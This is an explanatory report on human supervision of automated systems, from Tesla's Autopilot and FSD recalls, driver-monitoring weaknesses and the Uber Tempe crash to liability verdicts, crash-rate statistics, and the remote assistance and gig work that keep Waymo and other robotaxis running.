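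The German union Vereinigung Cockpit rejects a one-person cockpit in every phase of flight. Its objections, reported in Fliegerweb's *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab*, include the workload in an emergency, fatigue, and the security and delay of a data link to a pilot on the ground. The article opens with the jobs that the industry hopes to cut. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* likewise reports that the unions that welcomed the agency's decision were concerned about both safety and job security.

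A two-pilot rule protects pilots' jobs as well as passengers, so a union would have reason to support it even if the safety benefit were small. In that case the second pilot would partly fill a warm body role. That doesn't make the unions wrong. The Dutch-led researchers had no cockpit jobs to protect, and they found many of the same gaps. Some of their evidence came from pilots, who described their own fatigue and worried about the lack of cross-checking, but the 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness after a loss of cabin pressure does not depend on anyone's opinion. Manufacturers and airlines have a financial interest in allowing one pilot, and the manufacturers withheld details that might have supported their case.

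One way to separate the two motives is to ask each side in advance what evidence would change its mind. A union concerned only with safety should be able to name a test that a replacement for the second pilot would have to pass. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reproduces a statement in which pilots' representatives called the European study a "clear validation" of their concerns, but "not a final verdict".

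## Drivers who must supervise their car's automation

In driver supervision, a car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road and be ready to act. Many car owners now do this alone and without training, whereas airline pilots who supervise an autopilot train for years, pass regular checks and usually have a colleague beside them. A pilot at cruising altitude also often has minutes to deal with a fault, while a driver on a motorway may have only seconds to avoid an obstacle.

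### What the driver still has to do

Tesla's Autopilot combines two functions. One holds a set speed and slows the car for traffic ahead, and the other keeps it in its lane. The driver can cancel both by braking. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles turns, junctions and traffic lights. Despite its name, FSD needs a driver who watches constantly.

SAE International, an engineering body, calls such systems Level 2 on its scale of driving automation. At Level 3, the car drives itself under limited conditions, and the driver may look away until it signals them to take over. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which went on sale in Germany in 2022, worked in motorway traffic and gave the driver about ten seconds to take over.

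The main difference between the two levels is who has to notice a problem. A Level 3 car must recognise that it is reaching its limits and warn the driver in time. A Level 2 car may give a warning, but the driver is responsible even if it gives none. If the software does not recognise a parked fire engine, a Level 2 car may drive towards it at full speed without sounding an alarm.

A Level 2 driver therefore has a corrective role, fixing small errors such as when the car drifts towards the edge of the lane, and a resilience role, taking over when the system fails. She also has an accountability role. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* describes keeping both hands on the wheel and attention on the road as part of the driver's "continuous driving responsibility". In Baum and Laux's terms she is a switch, because the car keeps going unless she intervenes.

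To prevent a crash, the driver has to see the hazard, realise that the car will not deal with it, choose a response and carry it out. Someone driving by hand can skip the second step, because she knows whether she is braking. A supervising driver has to guess whether the car is about to brake, and waiting to find out uses up the time she needs to brake herself. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels more than 150 metres in five seconds.

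### How quickly people take over

Most experiments on takeover time use the Level 3 arrangement, because researchers can time the driver from the alarm. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds when drivers had been reading, and individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. A carmaker that set its warning period at the median would give many drivers too little time, although some of the slowest might have responded faster in an emergency.

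Drivers who get less warning to take over from automation react faster, but not necessarily better. In *Take over!* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but generally handled the situation worse. How quickly a driver puts her hands on the wheel is therefore an incomplete measure of whether she is in control.

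At Level 2 there may be no alarm, so Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested drivers without one in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. On a test track, 76 people supervised a car that steered itself reliably for about half an hour and then failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Twenty-one of them (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor an explanation of the system's limits beforehand prevented the crashes.

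These drivers evidently expected the car to act. Being on a test track may have encouraged this, since people may assume that researchers will not let them come to harm. Most drivers in the experiment avoided the object. Even so, the experiment shows a weakness in any device that checks where a driver is looking, because she can watch a hazard without realising that she must act.

### Ways to keep the driver attentive

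Carmakers mainly use three methods to hold drivers to their role, often in combination.

| Method | What the car checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Steering-wheel sensor** | Whether the driver applies a slight turning force | A driver with one hand on the wheel and her eyes on a phone |
| **Cabin camera** | Where the driver's face and eyes point | A driver in sunglasses or poor light, or one who looks at the road without following events |
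| **Lockout** | How often the driver has ignored warnings | A first lapse, or a driver who always responds just in time |

Tesla originally relied on a steering wheel sensor to check that drivers were paying attention, and some drivers found it easy to fool (AgriNews, 2023). A weight hung from the wheel can imitate a hand. The sensor can also wrongly warn an attentive driver whose grip is light.

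Since 2024, Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera to monitor drivers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that, according to Tesla's manual, camera monitoring does not activate if something covers the lens, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026 somebody filmed a driver in large sunglasses, apparently asleep at about 100 km/h on a Canadian highway with two children in the car. Other owners have reportedly fooled the camera with a doll's head. A US congressman has cited 43 videos of sleeping drivers. The videos show that the monitor can fail, but not how often, because people rarely post videos of drivers who stay awake.

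Warnings also change how drivers behave. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla for about a month. They drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. Over time they learned to respond to the first prompt before it escalated. A driver can do that by briefly tugging the wheel and then go back to her phone.

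The same year, the IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems and found 11 poor. Only one reached "acceptable". The IIHS wanted cars to check both the driver's gaze and hands, issue more than one kind of warning, slow down if the driver did not respond, and then block the system from restarting during that drive.

The threat of a lockout gives drivers a reason to respond to warnings. But a driver who loses Autopilot for a week still has to get to work, and she may use her phone while steering by hand. Whether the lockout improves safety depends on whether her inattention is more dangerous when she is supervising Autopilot or when she is steering.

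### The Tesla recall of December 2023

The first US death in a Tesla on Autopilot came in 2016, when a Model S in Florida drove under a lorry trailer crossing its path. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, closed its investigation without seeking a recall, though it criticised Tesla's marketing. It opened another investigation in August 2021 after 11 crashes involving emergency vehicles stopped at the scenes of earlier incidents.

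NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes how investigators eventually reviewed 956 crashes. They set aside about half because the data were inadequate, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. Of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path in 211, the car lost its grip on a slippery road in 145, and the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident in 111.

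NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the frontal crashes killed 14 people. In 109 of the crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The estimate was at least five seconds in 59 of these and less than two seconds in only eight. Across 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

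An attentive driver could have avoided many of these crashes, but one who had stopped following the road might not have recovered in time. In 50 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds. Drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator needed a median of about five seconds just to resume control. The agency still thought that prompt action could have made the crash less severe, even when the hazard appeared with the least warning.

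Drivers had these crashes while satisfying Tesla's attention monitor, which did not establish that they were ready to act. The investigation covered only crashes, so it cannot show how many times a supervising driver prevented one.

The accidental switch-offs happened because turning the wheel hard enough stopped Autopilot's automatic steering but could leave its cruise control on. The car then held its speed and began to drift. Investigators studied 55 such crashes in detail, and in 43 of them the car crashed within five seconds. Like the crew of Korean Air Lines Flight 007, the drivers were probably wrong about what the automation was doing.

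Tesla's design also discouraged drivers from helping to steer. The wheel resisted small corrections, and a larger one turned the automatic steering off. The systems NHTSA tested from other makers paused automatic steering while the driver steered, then resumed it on their own. The agency called Tesla an "industry outlier" for pairing weak checks on the driver with a system that was easy to switch on and did much of the driving.

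On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, almost all the cars it had built for the US market with Autopilot. Tesla wrote in its recall report that the feature's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". According to Digital Trends, the company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to act voluntarily. The remedy was a software update that the cars downloaded.

The update made warnings larger on some models and increased monitoring just after a driver turned on Autopilot and as the car approached traffic lights or stop signs away from motorways. It also suspended drivers from Autopilot for a week if the system had forced them off it three or five times, depending on whether the car had a cabin camera. A new option let drivers start both functions with one pull of a lever. With this option on, turning the wheel cancelled both functions, so the car slowed noticeably.

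### Checking whether the remedy worked

NHTSA closed the original investigation in April 2024 and opened another the same day to check the remedy. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars, from all three of the earlier groups. When the agency's engineers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began. The single-pull option was off by default in updated cars, and drivers could change the setting while driving.

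Twenty crashes do not prove that the update failed, because calculating a crash rate also requires the distance those cars travelled. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, and for counts of warnings and suspensions. Even these figures would need careful interpretation, because cars that received the update later may have had different drivers, and Tesla was changing other parts of the software at the same time.

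By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 cars had the remedy, about 99% of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That rate is far higher than is usual for recalls that require a visit to a garage. It measures how well Tesla delivered the update, not whether drivers now pay more attention.

### Full Self-Driving and the dispute over names

In 2024 Tesla renamed "Full Self-Driving Beta" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The word "Supervised" corrects the impression that the car can drive itself unsupervised, but people often leave it out. In December 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was asked whether drivers could text while using the system, and he replied that it depended on the surrounding traffic. Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every American state.

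The name "Autopilot" has caused a longer argument. NHTSA thinks it suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas other makers tend to choose words such as "assist" or "team". Tesla's defenders can reply that an aircraft autopilot also needs constant supervision, but car buyers may not know that. In a 2019 IIHS survey of about 2,000 drivers, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot". A third or fewer thought so for each of four other systems' names. The survey tested names on the general public, so Tesla owners who had used the system might have answered differently.

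Germany's transport ministry also called the name Full Self-Driving misleading. Tesla offered to sell the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving", but still sells it under the old name in the United States. The Dutch vehicle authority provisionally approved the system in April 2026. Germany backed approval across the European Union that October, and a vote could take place in December at the earliest.

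One NHTSA investigation of the system, opened in October 2024, concerns sun glare, fog and dust that blind the car's cameras. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, to assess whether the system detects when the cameras' view is impaired and warns the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026). Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and that this step typically precedes a recall. The agency had linked the problem to nine crashes, one fatal. Tesla's update might have prevented only three of the nine, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

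A driver who can see the fog still needs this warning, because she cannot see what the cameras see, and light that she finds merely unpleasant may have blinded them. The investigation effectively holds a Level 2 car to part of the requirement for a Level 3 car, which must detect when it is reaching its limits and alert the driver early.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened another inquiry, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, which covers about 2.9 million cars. According to Digital Trends, it followed more than 50 reported violations, including cars driving through red lights. A driver who sees her car approaching a red light too fast can stop it, but she has little time to decide that it won't stop on its own.

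Serious crashes continued in late 2026. On October 13, a Tesla drove through the cones and flares of a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but they had not confirmed that the system was active. Another Tesla crossed a median in Vineland, New Jersey, and killed a man. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data show its driver assistance was on. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more fatal crashes in the United States from federal filings.

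The published filings are redacted, which leaves much unexplained. "Engaged" can mean that the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so it may not have been steering at the end. Without the software version, the driver's actions and the warnings she received, outsiders cannot tell whether the car, the driver or both failed.

### The safety driver in Tempe

The people who supervise test cars are employees, so their employer can choose them, train them and watch them work. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, was travelling at about 39 miles per hour. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car.

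Her job was to watch the road, take over if the system made a mistake, and use a screen to flag events for the engineers. Uber had put two people in each car, one to drive and one to deal with the computer, until it removed the second person a few months before the crash. That gave the driver more to do when something interesting happened and left her alone during uneventful stretches.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash and found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, restarting its prediction of her path each time. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait for a second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms,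 so the alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, so that the two would not interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the emergency braking avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations. With it switched off, Vasquez, who was distracted, was the only safeguard in the final seconds.

Vasquez spent about a third of the journey looking away from the road, and looked up about one second before the impact. Her phone was streaming a television programme, although her lawyers disputed that she was watching it. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against complacency among the contributing factors. The car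 had a camera pointing at the driver, but managers seldom checked the recordings. Uber had no dedicated safety division.

In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within days of the crash.

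Vasquez only partly fits the definition of a moral crumple zone. She could have prevented the death and chose to look elsewhere, so she deserved some of the blame. The helmsmen of the USS John McCain, by contrast, did not realise that they had lost control of the steering. But Uber's managers could also have prevented the death, by keeping the second driver, leaving the emergency braking on or looking at the recordings, and they had more time to think. The criminal process dealt only with Vasquez's failure.

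An operator can be guilty and still absorb blame that belongs to others, though people sometimes use "crumple zone" to mean that the operator was innocent. A better test is to list everyone who could have prevented the accident, then compare what each could have done with the consequences each faced. By that test, the consequences in Tempe were clearly disproportionate, even though Vasquez was at fault.

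Uber evidently thought that one unsupervised driver had not been enough. When it returned to public roads at the end of 2018, it put two employees in each car, used a camera to monitor their attention in real time and left the automatic emergency braking on.

### How courts divide fault between driver and maker

A Miami jury took a different approach to a crash in the Florida Keys. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to find his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

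In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible and put most of the fault on McGee. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 快科技. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). It has also pointed out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrides the automatic speed control. A manufacturers' association is concerned that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The victims' side responds that Tesla misled McGee about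 how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would reduce them from $200 million to roughly $130 million. They argue that excessive damages discourage useful innovation. A very large award could do that, but it also gives a company a reason to improve driver monitoring before a regulator requires it.

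Much of the disagreement is about whether a driver's inattention excuses the carmaker. If drivers rarely stop paying attention, the maker can reasonably treat McGee as an exception, but if its design makes inattention common, it can foresee crashes like his and ought to design for them. NHTSA took the second view of Autopilot before the recall and called the misuse "foreseeable". A driver can still be at fault for foreseeable misuse, so a jury may blame both the driver and the maker.

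Other cases have ended before a jury could decide them. In February 2023 a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine parked across a California motorway, killing the driver and injuring his brother. In May 2025 the judge allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed, and reportedly described the name "Autopilot" as misleading. Tesla settled the case confidentially, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). A settlement compensates the family but produces no public finding about the car's design or the driver's conduct.

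### Comparing crash rates

Tesla argues that its systems save lives because cars using them crash less often per mile than cars in general. It has repeatedly described FSD as much safer than a human driver. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) called the analysis behind this claim "weak and misleading", citing a Reuters investigation. Markey is a longstanding critic of Tesla, but some of the statistical problems are easy to check.

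Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Suppose cars crash once every 3 million miles on motorways and once every million miles elsewhere, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 90% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of manually driven miles are on motorways, cars will crash once every 2.5 million miles with Autopilot on and once every 1.25 million miles with it off. The difference in roads alone would make Autopilot look twice as safe.

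The definition of a crash can distort the comparison further. NHTSA notes that Tesla usually publishes miles per crash in which an airbag or a similar safety device deployed. In national data for 2021, an airbag deployed in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would make its cars look more than five times as safe as other cars even if they were no safer. A fair comparison would use the same kind of crash, on similar roads, in cars of similar age and with similar drivers.

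Tesla also does not learn of every crash. A car can send a crash report only if it has a mobile signal and a working antenna, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that the company had not learned of through these reports. A company that counted only crashes within five seconds of Autopilot switching off could also miss up to 12 of the 55 crashes that followed an accidental override.

Even a perfect comparison of crash rates would measure the car and driver together. If FSD tried to run a red light and the driver braked, the trip would count as crash-free. This is the right measure for a buyer who intends to supervise carefully, but it does not show what would happen if she stopped supervising. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how often drivers intervened and how many of those interventions prevented a crash.

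Independent evidence that partial automation makes driving safer is limited. In 2024 the IIHS and an affiliated institute studied Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing evidence that it prevented crashes. Simpler features such as automatic emergency braking, which work while the driver remains in control, have a much better record of preventing crashes. A carmaker could therefore give customers many of the safety benefits without asking them to supervise automated driving.

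### Whether an ordinary owner can supervise a car

More reliable software does not necessarily reduce crashes, because drivers pay less attention when it rarely fails. Suppose a system needs the driver to intervene once every 1,000 miles and the driver fails to do so 1% of the time. The car will crash once every 100,000 miles. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable but the driver then misses 10% of its failures, the crash rate will stay the same. Nobody knows the real numbers, and attention may fall by less than this. But a manufacturer that measures only how often its software fails will overestimate the gain in safety.

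Automation supervised by a car's owner still has some advantages. People driving by hand also look at their phones and fall asleep, and a car that stays in its lane may save them. On a long, dull journey, a driver who no longer has to make constant small corrections might have more attention for the traffic. However, Bainbridge's evidence suggests that this help is most useful when the workload is high, and Level 2 systems work best on easy roads, where it is low.

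Airlines can also require pilots to practise failures in a simulator, but carmakers do not require this of their customers. A short course might help owners understand what the car cannot do, but some drivers on the test track crashed even though they knew its limits. Training would have to let drivers experience the car failing to react, preferably more than once, and few buyers would volunteer for that.

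Car design offers more room for improvement. Makers can let the driver steer alongside the automation, as some already do, so that she stays physically involved. They can also limit the automation to roads it was designed for, and have it slow the car to a stop if the driver does not respond. These measures each make the system less convenient, which may explain why makers leave some of them out.

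Carmakers could test which measures keep drivers attentive. Tesla can send different software to different cars overnight, so it could randomly assign owners to stricter or looser monitoring and compare how quickly they respond, how often they intervene, and eventually how often they crash. It would have to set a minimum standard of monitoring for every group and publish the results even if the strictest version proved both safest and least popular. A regulator could make such a trial a condition of approving any remedy for driver inattention.

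## The work robotaxis still need from people

A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, so no owner has to watch the road. Waymo, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading American service and provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026).

A robotaxi's software steers, brakes and follows the route. A taxi driver also closes doors that passengers leave open, lifts suitcases, helps people who cannot get in alone, and decides what to do when a street is blocked. The driver also responds if a passenger collapses or a firefighter wants the car moved. Robotaxi companies have dropped some of these tasks, given others to software, and hired people to do the rest, often remotely.

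| What a taxi driver does | Who does it for a robotaxi |
|---|---|
| **Closes a door left open** | A courier or tow-truck driver, paid by the job |
| **Loads bags** | The passenger |
| **Helps a disabled passenger in and out** | Nobody on board |
| **Notices illness** | Remote staff, if they can see or hear the passenger |
| **Talks to police and firefighters** | Staff on a telephone line |
| **Keeps the car clean** | Remote staff who check it and depot workers who clean it |
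| **Decides what to do at a blocked street** | Software, sometimes with advice from remote staff |

### Couriers who close doors

Waymo's cars will not set off with a door open, because the passenger may still be getting out and the door could hit a cyclist or a parked car. A taxi driver would look round, then reach back or get out and shut the door. Waymo's current cars have no motor to close it, so they stay where they are, sometimes in a traffic lane, until somebody closes it by hand.

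In February 2026 Waymo and the delivery company DoorDash confirmed a pilot in Atlanta in which the DoorDash app alerts nearby couriers when a passenger leaves a Waymo car's door ajar. 404 Media's *Waymo Is Getting DoorDashers to Close Doors on Self Driving Cars* reported pay of around $10 in one case. *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid* (Gioino, 2026) describes a courier's screenshot of an offer of $6.25 for accepting the job and another $5 for completing it.

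Waymo already had a similar arrangement in Los Angeles through Honk, an app that passes jobs to towing companies. Gioino, drawing on the Washington Post, reports that drivers earned up to $24 for closing a door and $80 for towing a car, but could spend an hour looking for the vehicle. The Independent's *Waymo is paying DoorDash drivers to close robotaxi doors left open* gives a maximum of $20 for a door. The owner of one towing company said he did about three Waymo jobs a week, including towing cars that had failed to reach a charging station, so the work would add only a little to a towing business's income.

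The companies expect to replace the couriers. Future Waymo vehicles should close their own doors, though Min reports in *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving* that there was no timeline. A Waymo spokesperson had called the problem "not too common". Waymo reported 400,000 weekly trips and 3,000 cars that month. If, for illustration, passengers left a door open on one trip in 1,000, Waymo would need 400 door closings a week. At $11.25 each, the closings would cost about $78 per car per year, so a door motor might not pay for itself in saved fees. The better reason to fit one is that a stationary car earns nothing and may block the street.

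A driver who gets out to shut the door may also see a phone on the back seat or a coat caught in the door. A courier who shuts it might see them too, but a motor would close the door without anyone looking.

### Passengers who are asleep, ill or need help

A driver does part of the job just by being in the car. *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* (King, 2026) links the filth that Waymo's staff find in its cars to the absence of a driver to deter bad behaviour. *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) includes an interview with a depot worker who has to deal with it. Waymo's staff now do the cleaning, and its remote staff can do some of the noticing by checking whether a car is clean, but they usually find a mess after somebody has made it.

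Passengers also fall asleep. *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (The Star, 2026) describes a man who dozed off on his way home from a party in Los Angeles and woke to find firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right. A taxi driver would have told him they had arrived, and shaken his shoulder if he didn't wake.

Remote staff can speak to a passenger through the car but cannot touch him, and a heavy sleeper may look much like someone who has had a stroke. Sending a fire crew is defensible when nobody can tell the difference, but it means a public emergency service does a job that a taxi driver did in a few seconds.

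Remote staff can notice more at some companies than at others. Motional, another robotaxi developer, does not give the people who advise its cars access to cameras or microphones inside the cabin. This protects passengers' privacy, but it also prevents those staff from seeing that someone has collapsed. Tesla's remote staff can talk with passengers who ask for help, though an unconscious passenger would be unable to ask.

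Whether a robotaxi helps disabled passengers depends on what they needed the driver for. A blind person with a guide dog no longer has to worry that the driver will refuse the dog, which some drivers do although American law forbids it. Someone who cannot drive because of epilepsy can travel alone at any hour. But drivers also call out to blind passengers, lead them to the right door and fold wheelchairs into the boot. Someone who needs an arm to lean on while moving from a wheelchair to the seat may be unable to use a robotaxi alone. A motorised door would help a passenger who can't pull a handle, but not one who needs lifting into the seat.

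Companies could restore this help by stationing staff at busy pick-up points or letting passengers book an attendant. The California Public Utilities Commission, which must approve Waymo's passenger safety plan, could raise the matter when it reviews the plan. CPUC (2026) records Waymo's request to update the plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle, the Ojai. The plan could state which passengers need physical help and who will give it. Researchers could also compare how often disabled people complete the trips they want by taxi and by robotaxi, including people who never book because they know nobody will be there to help.

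### How remote assistance works

Remote staff also advise the car. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless lorries, compared the job to that of a dispatcher who gives information to a human lorry driver. Waymo rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Its agents answer one question, then return to a pool to wait for a request from another car.

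A robotaxi sends a request to a person when its driving software meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. A Waymo car may send one even if its software could continue with high confidence, because the company treats the answer as an extra check. A Motional car first stops safely, then sends its proposed plan.

Waymo's system assigns each request to an agent who has passed a test for that type of question. The simplest questions include whether the car is empty. At Zoox, which Amazon owns, staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and see the software's next planned move. They may describe the scene, approve a plan or suggest a path around an obstacle.

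The car handles its own steering, braking and collision avoidance. Its software checks the advice against sensor data and can delay or reject it. In an example from Waymo's letter, an agent proposed a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross it. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make space and rejoined traffic as the agent had suggested.

Remote staff usually answer a car's request in seconds, and Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before the answer arrives. If the connection fails, the companies' cars should reach a safe place and stop. If remote advice can't get a car moving again, Motional may send staff to it.

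Tesla goes further than the others by letting its staff drive a robotaxi themselves as a last resort, starting from a near standstill and at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 it had not used the tool outside training.

This design avoids one of the problems Bainbridge described. Staff see only cars that have requested help, so nobody has to watch a screen for hours waiting for a rare failure. But an agent sees the scene for the first time when the request arrives, like a pilot called back to the cockpit. The design also depends on the software detecting when it needs help, and no request goes out if it mistakes a closed lane for an open one.

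The car's ability to reject advice is not a complete safeguard either. All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would ignore dangerous suggestions. But *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by his office, cites a National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave the car incorrect information. This was the reverse of automation bias, because the machine accepted a person's wrong answer.

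People are also better than software at judging when to stop and look. In 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had already hit. A human driver would probably have got out to look for her. Waymo designs its cars to alert a person about a tenth of a second after a collision, but to pull over whether or not that person confirms. Pulling over is usually right, but it is dangerous if somebody is under the car.

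### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo told Markey that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. The agents work at four sites. About half are in the United States, in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest are in two cities in the Philippines. A more experienced group, the Event Response Team, works only in the United States and handles collisions, towing and conversations with police.

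The staffing is less thin than it sounds. At 400,000 trips a week, the fleet was completing about 2,400 an hour, or 34 for each agent. If every trip produced one request that took half a minute, an agent would be busy for 17 minutes of each hour. The real workload may be heavier, since some trips produce several requests and a collision can occupy someone for much longer.

The other companies gave locations but no headcounts. Tesla's staff are in Austin and Palo Alto, Motional's in Las Vegas, May Mobility's in Michigan, and Aurora's in Texas and Pennsylvania. Zoox has several American centres but did not list them.

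Markey's office objects that Waymo's staff in the Philippines need a local driving licence rather than an American one, and may not know American road rules. Waymo says it trains them in those rules. Motional waives its licence requirement for a few staff who cannot get one because of a physical disability. That seems reasonable if the job is to judge a scene. It also opens the work to people whom the taxi trade has largely excluded.

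The office also criticises the delay on the connection, which Waymo put at a median of 150 milliseconds one way for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A tenth of a second hardly matters when the car keeps control while the person takes several seconds to understand the picture. Delay matters more at Tesla, where a person may be steering. Research cited by the office suggests remote driving can become dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds, during which a car going 10 miles per hour travels about 1.3 metres. Tesla gave no figure for its delay.

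None of the seven companies would disclose how often cars need this help. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests would reveal little, because the software resolves most of them without an answer from a person. Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed the car's driving plan, which would have met that objection, but Waymo treated that figure as a trade secret too. Motional gave a partial answer, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and that the share has since fallen to about 6%. The drop suggests that its software has become better at getting round these obstacles, but it does not show how many requests remain.

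Public bodies have been asking for such data for years. The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) gives "SF doesn't know" as the answer to how many driverless cars had stopped unexpectedly.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes sent a request asking a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in requests created a backlog. Cars stood still in the road while they waited for an answer.

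The figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in some reports seems to count stoppages, not cars. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* gives nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars had entered the area affected by the outage, so some must have stalled more than once.

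The delays also affected emergency services. A city dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's line for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reports that stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve 62 or 63 cars. Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks moved most of them, and first responders moved at least two.

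Waymo blamed the scale of the emergency, with some justification. Human drivers were stuck as well, police were directing traffic, and the city had advised residents to stay at home. But human drivers at a junction whose traffic lights are out do not have to wait for a reply from remote staff in Arizona or the Philippines. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault.

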